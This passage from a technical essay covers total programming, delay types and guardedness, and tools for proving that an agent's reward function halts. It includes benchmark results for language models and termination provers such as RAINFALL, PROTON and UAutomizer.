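Conversely, every program in P halts within a primitive recursive number of steps. P therefore contains programs for exactly the functions computable within such a bound. Any program for a function missing from P must take more than F₃(n) steps on infinitely many inputs n, where F₃ is a function in the fast-growing hierarchy. The unlimited interpreter for P is one of these missing functions. For a stronger theory T, the missing functions take even longer to compute, because their running times exceed every bound that T can prove total.

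This also limits which functions Blum's theorem can affect. The new program consists of e, a program for the bound b and a simulator of fixed size. So if the shortest program in P for a function is vastly longer than e, every program in P that bounds e's running time must be vastly long too. A reward function that takes n² or 2ⁿ steps has a bound that fits on one line, so its shortest program in P is not vastly longer than e.

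### Loops as data

A total language can also describe a computation that may never end, provided that describing it is separate from running it. Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, introduces what programmers now call the delay type. A delayed number is either "return k", where k is a number, or "later d", where d is another delayed number. The chain of "laters" may be endless. In this form, C becomes

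C(1, k) = return k

C(n, k) = later C(next(n), k + 1) if n is greater than 1

where next(n) is the next number in the sequence and k counts the steps. C(6, 0) consists of eight "laters" followed by "return 8". If some starting number never reaches 1, its result is an endless chain of "laters". A total language can accept this definition because each call produces one more piece of the chain before the next call begins. Capretta shows that the delay type is enough to represent every recursive function between two given types.

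Anyone who uses the function can also see from its type that it may not halt. C now returns a delayed number, so a planning program that expects an ordinary number cannot use it directly. Someone has to extract the number first, either by removing a limited number of "laters" or by proving that the chain ends. No total program can extract a number from every chain without a limit, because it would never finish on an endless one.

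In *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, Conor McBride treats a recursive call as a request. Given an input, the program returns either an answer or a request for the answer on another input, with instructions for using that answer. A separate program, the runner, determines how to handle the requests. In *Free general recursion*, Huang (2023) implements this in Lean with a program that counts how often a Collatz sequence triples a number. On input 6, the program requests the answer for 3 and returns it unchanged. On input 3, it requests the answer for 10 and adds 1. Following all the requests from 6 gives 2, because the sequence triples only 3 and 5.

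McBride shows that the same definition can have several runners. One might stop after a fixed number of requests, and another might turn the requests into a delayed value. According to Idris' *Data.Recursion.Free*, a library based on the paper, users can run such a computation for a while, or to completion if they can prove it total. Huang's version also includes an unlimited runner, marked as unsafe. In practice, a step limit may be all a programmer wants. Wadler (2018), in *Progress + Preservation = Evaluation*, considered the delay type for a textbook evaluator but chose a step count because it was easier to explain.

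McBride calls the claim that total programming gives up Turing-completeness a "false confession". This is fair in that a total language can describe every computation, but an interpreter that can run all of them without a limit must still come from outside the language, and McBride's method doesn't supply one. The method does let a designer write a reward function once and decide separately whether to run it with a proof that it halts or with a limit on how long it runs.

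### Agents that should never stop

An agent that controls a power station is not supposed to halt. A total language can still express its main loop as an endless process:

agent(h) = choose an action a for history h, then for each observation o continue as agent(hao)

A process meant to run forever needs to be productive, which means that it always produces its next output after finitely many steps. In the mailing-list thread *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded* (2007), McBride answered the objection that an operating system isn't meant to terminate by writing that it is "supposed to remain responsive". The agent's loop is productive if choosing an action always halts, which usually requires its reward function to halt.

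A process is productive exactly when the program that takes n and returns the process's nth output is total. For the agent, this must hold for every possible series of observations. Turing's circle-free machines, which print infinitely many digits, are productive in this sense. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine is circle-free, so none can decide whether an arbitrary process is productive.

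Compilers therefore use a simpler test called guardedness. A process passes if it always produces some output before calling itself. *Inductive and Coinductive Components of Corecursive Functions in Coq* (2008) describes productivity and guardedness as the counterparts of termination and structural recursion. Like structural recursion, guardedness rejects some harmless programs. Suppose an agent considers one plan after another and outputs only those that score above zero. It can reject a plan and call itself without producing any output, so it fails the test even if there is always another plan that scores above zero. The paper gives a method for handling many such cases by separating the search for the next output from the endless repetition. The programmer then has to prove that each search ends.

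Such proofs can be difficult. *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes* discusses a short program by Richard Bird that refers to its own output as it produces the prime numbers. Bird's textbook includes an exercise to prove that the program works, but the hint for the solution is incorrect.

### Turner's case and Harper's

David Turner argued that functional programming, in which programs consist of equations, should allow only programs that halt or are productive. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) distinguishes data, which are finite, from codata, which may be infinite. The main benefit of Turner's restriction is that programmers can reason about programs with ordinary algebra. A general language accepts the definition loop(n) = 1 + loop(n). Subtracting loop(0) from both sides of loop(0) = 1 + loop(0) gives 0 = 1, so programmers who allow such definitions must check that a value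 exists before using algebra on it. *Total Functional Programming* (Turner, 2004) contains a longer version of the argument.

Totality also lets the compiler choose the fastest order of evaluation, because every order gives the same answer, according to *Total functional programming*, a blog post summarising Turner's paper. In most general languages, "false and x" returns false even if x loops forever, but "x and false" loops because the computer evaluates the left side first. Turner concedes that total languages aren't Turing-complete, and offers codata for programs such as operating systems. He also observes that most programs already use structural recursion or its counterpart for codata.

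Harper agrees that infinite loops are bugs and that total languages can handle endless processes. He doubts that guaranteed termination is worth much, since a total program may take so long that it "might as well diverge for all practical purposes". He also objects to fixing the permitted termination arguments in advance. The Collatz program is a few lines long, but if someone proves that it halts, Harper expects the proof to be complicated. In a language like System T, the program itself would have to reflect that complexity. He prefers the approach of NuPRL, a proof assistant he worked on, in which programs are written in a general language. Its core theory still requires a termination proof, but the proof is separate from the code and doesn't slow the code down.

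Harper's objection is strongest against languages like System T, which force programmers to add counters to their code. It is weaker against Lean or Dafny, where a programmer can write the greatest common divisor function unchanged and supply the sum of the two numbers as a termination measure. These systems combine much of what Turner and Harper each want, because the code stays short and the compiler still requires a proof. The remaining dispute is whether programmers should be able to run a program without a termination proof. That freedom is useful for exploring the Collatz conjecture, but an agent that has to wait for its reward function to return has good reason to give it up.

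## Finding termination proofs with tools and language models

Lean and Dafny find simple ranking measures on their own, but the programmer has to supply one for harder functions. Other tools search for termination proofs automatically, and researchers have begun to use language models to help. An agent could use the same methods to look for a certificate for a reward function that lacks one.

### What a search can settle

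The simplest search generates every text in order of length and gives each one to the checker until the checker accepts one as a proof in T of Tot(e). This search eventually finds a certificate for e if one exists, and otherwise runs forever. While it runs, the system can't tell whether e has no certificate or the search just hasn't reached it yet. Logicians call a problem semi-decidable when a procedure can confirm every "yes" in this way but not every "no".

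The system could also look for a proof in T that e is not total. Running both searches in parallel settles the question for more programs, but if T is 1-consistent, neither search ends for G, the program that looks for contradictions in T.

The search therefore needs a budget, and no program can compute one large enough for a failed search to show that e has no certificate. Suppose a program could take any e and return a length such that e either has a certificate no longer than this or has none at all. Let e be a program that ignores its input and runs p on x, as in the proof that totality is undecidable. A 1-consistent T has a certificate for e exactly when p halts on x, so trying every text up to the computed length would solve the halting problem. A failed search therefore leaves open whether e always halts.

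Trying every text is also far too slow. With 64 symbols, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁶ texts of length 20, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Practical tools search only for certain kinds of argument, so they may miss even a short certificate.

### How automatic provers work

A common method is to fix a template for the ranking measure and solve for its coefficients. For a loop that changes x and y, the template might be ax + by + c. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this template fails. While x is above 0, the loop subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If x starts at 5 and y at −2, x takes the values 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2, and the loop stops.

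Each round lowers the measure ax + by + c by ay − b. If a is not 0, this amount is negative for some y, so the measure rises. If a is 0, the measure falls only if b is negative, and it then drops below zero as y grows, possibly long before the loop stops. A measure with two phases works instead. In the first phase, −y falls until it is negative. From then on y is positive, so x falls in every round.

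A measure only has to fall in states that the program can reach. Suppose a program sets d to 1 and then subtracts d from x until x is no longer positive. A prover that checks only the loop will reject x as a measure, because x doesn't fall when d is 0. To rule out that case, the prover needs an invariant, a fact that holds in every reachable state, such as d = 1. *Efficient Ranking Function-Based Termination Analysis with Bi-Directional Feedback* (2024) proposes separate searches for measures and invariants. If a proposed measure fails only in an unreachable state, the invariant search uses that state to look for an invariant that excludes it.

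Programs with several loops often need several measures. *Transition Invariants* (Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2004) proves a theorem that lets a prover combine them. A program halts if there is a finite list of measures, none of which can fall forever, and at least one of them is lower in the later state for every pair of states in a run. If a run were infinite, Ramsey's theorem would give an endless series of states along which a single measure kept falling, which is impossible. Comparing only neighbouring states would not be enough, because two measures could take turns falling and rising forever.

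Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld (2026), in *Transition Invariants Revisited*, give an example with nested loops. The outer loop lowers x by 1 each time, and the inner loop counts y from 0 up to x. When the program goes from x = 3, y = 2 to x = 2, y = 0, the inner loop's measure x − y rises from 1 to 2, but x falls. Between any two visits to the inner loop, at least one of x and x − y falls.

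UAutomizer divides a program into paths. It picks a path that would repeat a loop forever, finds a reason this can't happen, and removes every path that the same reason rules out. If no infinite path is left, the program halts. AProVE runs the program with symbols in place of the inputs to build a graph of possible states. It turns the cycles in this graph into smaller systems of rules about integers and analyses each system separately.

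Provers also search for proofs that a program does not halt. One way is to save a copy of the state and check whether the program can return to it. This isn't always enough when numbers can grow without limit. For example, if x starts even, a loop that adds 2 to x while x is even runs forever without repeating a state. A prover can instead find a set of states that the program never leaves, in this case the even numbers.

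PROTON uses a model checker, a tool that explores a program's possible states, to search for repeating loop states. If this search fails, PROTON falls back on "high-confidence" termination checks, which are weaker than a proof (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, 2026). It still won the termination category of the 2026 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). UAutomizer came second and AProVE third (SV-COMP, 2026).

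### Asking a language model whether a program halts

Sultan and colleagues tested five language models on 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. About 66% of the programs halt on every input. The models could answer "halts", "doesn't always halt" or "unknown", and the competition's scoring punishes wrong answers heavily:

- 2 points for correctly answering that a program always halts
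- 1 point for correctly answering that it doesn't, with a valid witness
- 0 points for "unknown", or for a correct "doesn't always halt" without a valid witness
- −16 points for wrongly answering that a program doesn't always halt
- −32 points for wrongly answering that it does

A witness is extra output that lets another program check the answer. Here the witness is a graph of an infinite path, which UAutomizer checks. Under these rules, answering "halts" is better than "unknown" only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%.

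The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model. In one test, they scored a single answer chosen at random. In another, they drew ten answers and ignored any that were "unknown". If the rest agreed, they scored that verdict, and if not, they counted the result as "unknown".

| Model | Score with one answer | Score with ten answers | Correct "doesn't always halt" verdicts with a valid witness |
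|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

The maximum possible score was 4,079. In the competition, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third. The comparison is approximate because the models and the tools used different amounts and kinds of computing power. The official competition also accepts a witness if any one of several validators accepts it, while the study used only UAutomizer as a validator.

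For a "halts" verdict, the models only had to return "true", without a proof, and the researchers compared this with the known answer. The study therefore measures how well models predict halting, and an agent could not use their verdicts as proofs. For programs that don't always halt, the models also had to supply a witness as evidence, and even GPT-5 failed to produce a valid one for more than half of its correct verdicts on these programs.

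The competition was equally lenient towards the tools. Beyer and colleagues point out that the standard witness formats did not cover termination proofs. They introduced one that does, based on Podelski and Rybalchenko's theorem, and 11 provers and 4 validators used it in a demonstration category at SV-COMP 2026.

Requiring ten answers to agree reduces random errors, but the answers come from the same model, which may make the same mistake ten times. GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in programs with several threads. The programs it wrongly said would halt were also longer, averaging about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly said would halt.

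Sultan and colleagues also asked for a formula describing the inputs on which a program runs forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct formula 87% of the time on the first attempt. On another 40 with conditions involving products or squares, this fell to 77%. An agent could use such a formula to avoid giving its reward function inputs on which it would never halt. However, the researchers counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to one a person had written, and an agent with a new reward function would have no such formula to compare with.

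In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) reported similar results on a smaller test. CWM is a language model trained partly on records of running Python programs. The test contains 230 short Python programs, half of which always halt. To claim that a program doesn't always halt, the model must name an input that makes the program run forever. The claim counts as correct if the program is known to run forever on some input and runs for more than five seconds on the named one. CWM and Qwen3-32B both scored about 94% when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning they scored 37% and 49%, no better than always answering "halts".

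The team warns that real software is larger and contains hundreds or thousands of halting loops for every one that runs forever. If a model classified 94% of each kind correctly and 1,000 loops halted for every one that didn't, it would raise about 60 false alarms for every loop that runs forever.

### Asking a language model for a measure

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 2025 models. Li and colleagues tested later ones on a task closer to certification, in which the model proposes a ranking measure and UAutomizer checks it. Their system, RAINFALL, gives the model a program with four gaps around a loop. The model fills them with code that keeps track of the measure, and with assertions that the measure falls in every round, is not negative when a round begins, and becomes negative only when the loop is about to stop. (The conditions for measures with several parts are more complicated.)

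RAINFALL then makes three checks:

1. The model has not changed the original program. In the example with x and y, a model might replace "subtract y from x" with "subtract 1 from x". Then x is a valid measure, but for the wrong program.
2. The assertions include every condition that a ranking measure has to meet.
3. UAutomizer can prove that the assertions always hold.

If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. For the same example, a model proposed the measure −y followed by x − 2. UAutomizer found that both parts are negative at x = 1 and y = 1, even though the loop runs again from there. The model replaced x − 2 with x, and the new measure passed. RAINFALL returns "Unknown" after six unsuccessful queries.

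The researchers used 358 C programs that each have a single loop and always halt. They ran three competition tools and LOOPY, an earlier system that asks a language model for measures and has another verifier check them. LOOPY and RAINFALL both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| System | Programs proved to halt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AProVE | 282 | 78.8% |
| UAutomizer | 283 | 79.1% |
| PROTON | 311 | 86.9% |
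| LOOPY | 314 | 87.7% |
| RAINFALL | 333 | 93.0% |
| RAINFALL or PROTON | 346 | 96.6% |

RAINFALL proved 302 of these after a single query, and the rest after the model corrected its mistakes. The researchers also tried other models on 170 of the programs. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 163, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 160. The average cost per program was about 9 cents for GPT-5.5, 1.5 cents for DeepSeek and 29 cents for Claude.

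These results are more useful to an agent than correct predictions, because a wrong measure should fail the checks. But they may overstate how well the method would work on new reward functions. The programs are public, so the models may have seen them during training, and Li and colleagues leave programs with several loops to future work. The success rate also varies by model. With Qwen-Plus, the method proved termination for only 138 of the 170 programs.

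Language models also write proofs for proof assistants. Claude, for example, worked on translating the busy beaver proof into Lean. People had already found that proof, so the translation is not evidence that a model can find a new termination argument of similar difficulty.

### Checking what a search finds

Checking a certificate that includes every step usually takes little computation compared with finding it. But a ranking measure is only part of a certificate, which must also prove that the measure falls in every reachable state. No procedure can prove this for all programs and measures, so RAINFALL gives UAutomizer 60 seconds for each attempt. RAINFALL failed on nine of the 170 programs. In three of those cases, the model had found a valid measure, and UAutomizer verified it when given 600 seconds.

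Provers also make mistakes. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026), a report on a competition for termination provers, describes a faulty termination proof by AProVE and a bug in another tool, NTI. Two other tools, VeryMax and KoAT, gave conflicting answers to the same problem, and the conflict remained unresolved. Certificates can settle such disputes. An author submitted 16 new examples as non-terminating, but tools proved that one of them terminates, and their proofs passed certification.

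An agent could therefore use a prover or a language model as a proposer, as in Amin's design, and leave the decision to a separate checker. If a certificate failed, the agent would know only that this certificate was invalid. Frohn suspects, for instance, that many certificates from a tool called Matchbox failed because the system stopped the tool while it was still printing them.

The proof must also model the numbers the computer actually uses. Li and colleagues ignore integer overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the memory set aside for it. A loop that adds 1 to i as long as i is at most n always halts if integers are unlimited. But with 32-bit integers that wrap round from the largest value to the smallest, it runs forever when n is 2,147,483,647, because i can never exceed n.

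### What to do when the search fails

If a system exhausts its budget without certifying or refuting that a reward function always halts, it should not run the function without a limit. If it accepted every function it had not refuted, someone could get a partial function accepted just by making it hard to analyse. A language model's prediction that the function halts is a good reason to search longer, but it does not replace a certificate.

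The best remedy is often to rewrite the function. A designer can remove a step that doesn't affect the result, such as the Collatz computation in S′, or replace a search with a loop whose number of rounds is fixed in advance. The designer gives up nothing if the new version demonstrably computes the intended scores.

Another option is to limit the inputs. *Accurate Inference of Termination Conditions* (2026) presents a method that repeatedly finds states from which a program never halts, excludes them, and uses a prover to check that the program halts on the rest. An agent could test each input against the resulting condition before running the function. With C, it could accept only starting numbers below 2⁷¹, because computers have confirmed that C halts on all of them. The designer still has to decide what score to give when an input fails the test.

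If neither remedy works, the system can run the function with fuel, while the designer monitors how often the fuel runs out and on which inputs. The system can keep searching for a certificate in the background, with a larger budget or a better prover, and remove the fuel limit if it finds one.
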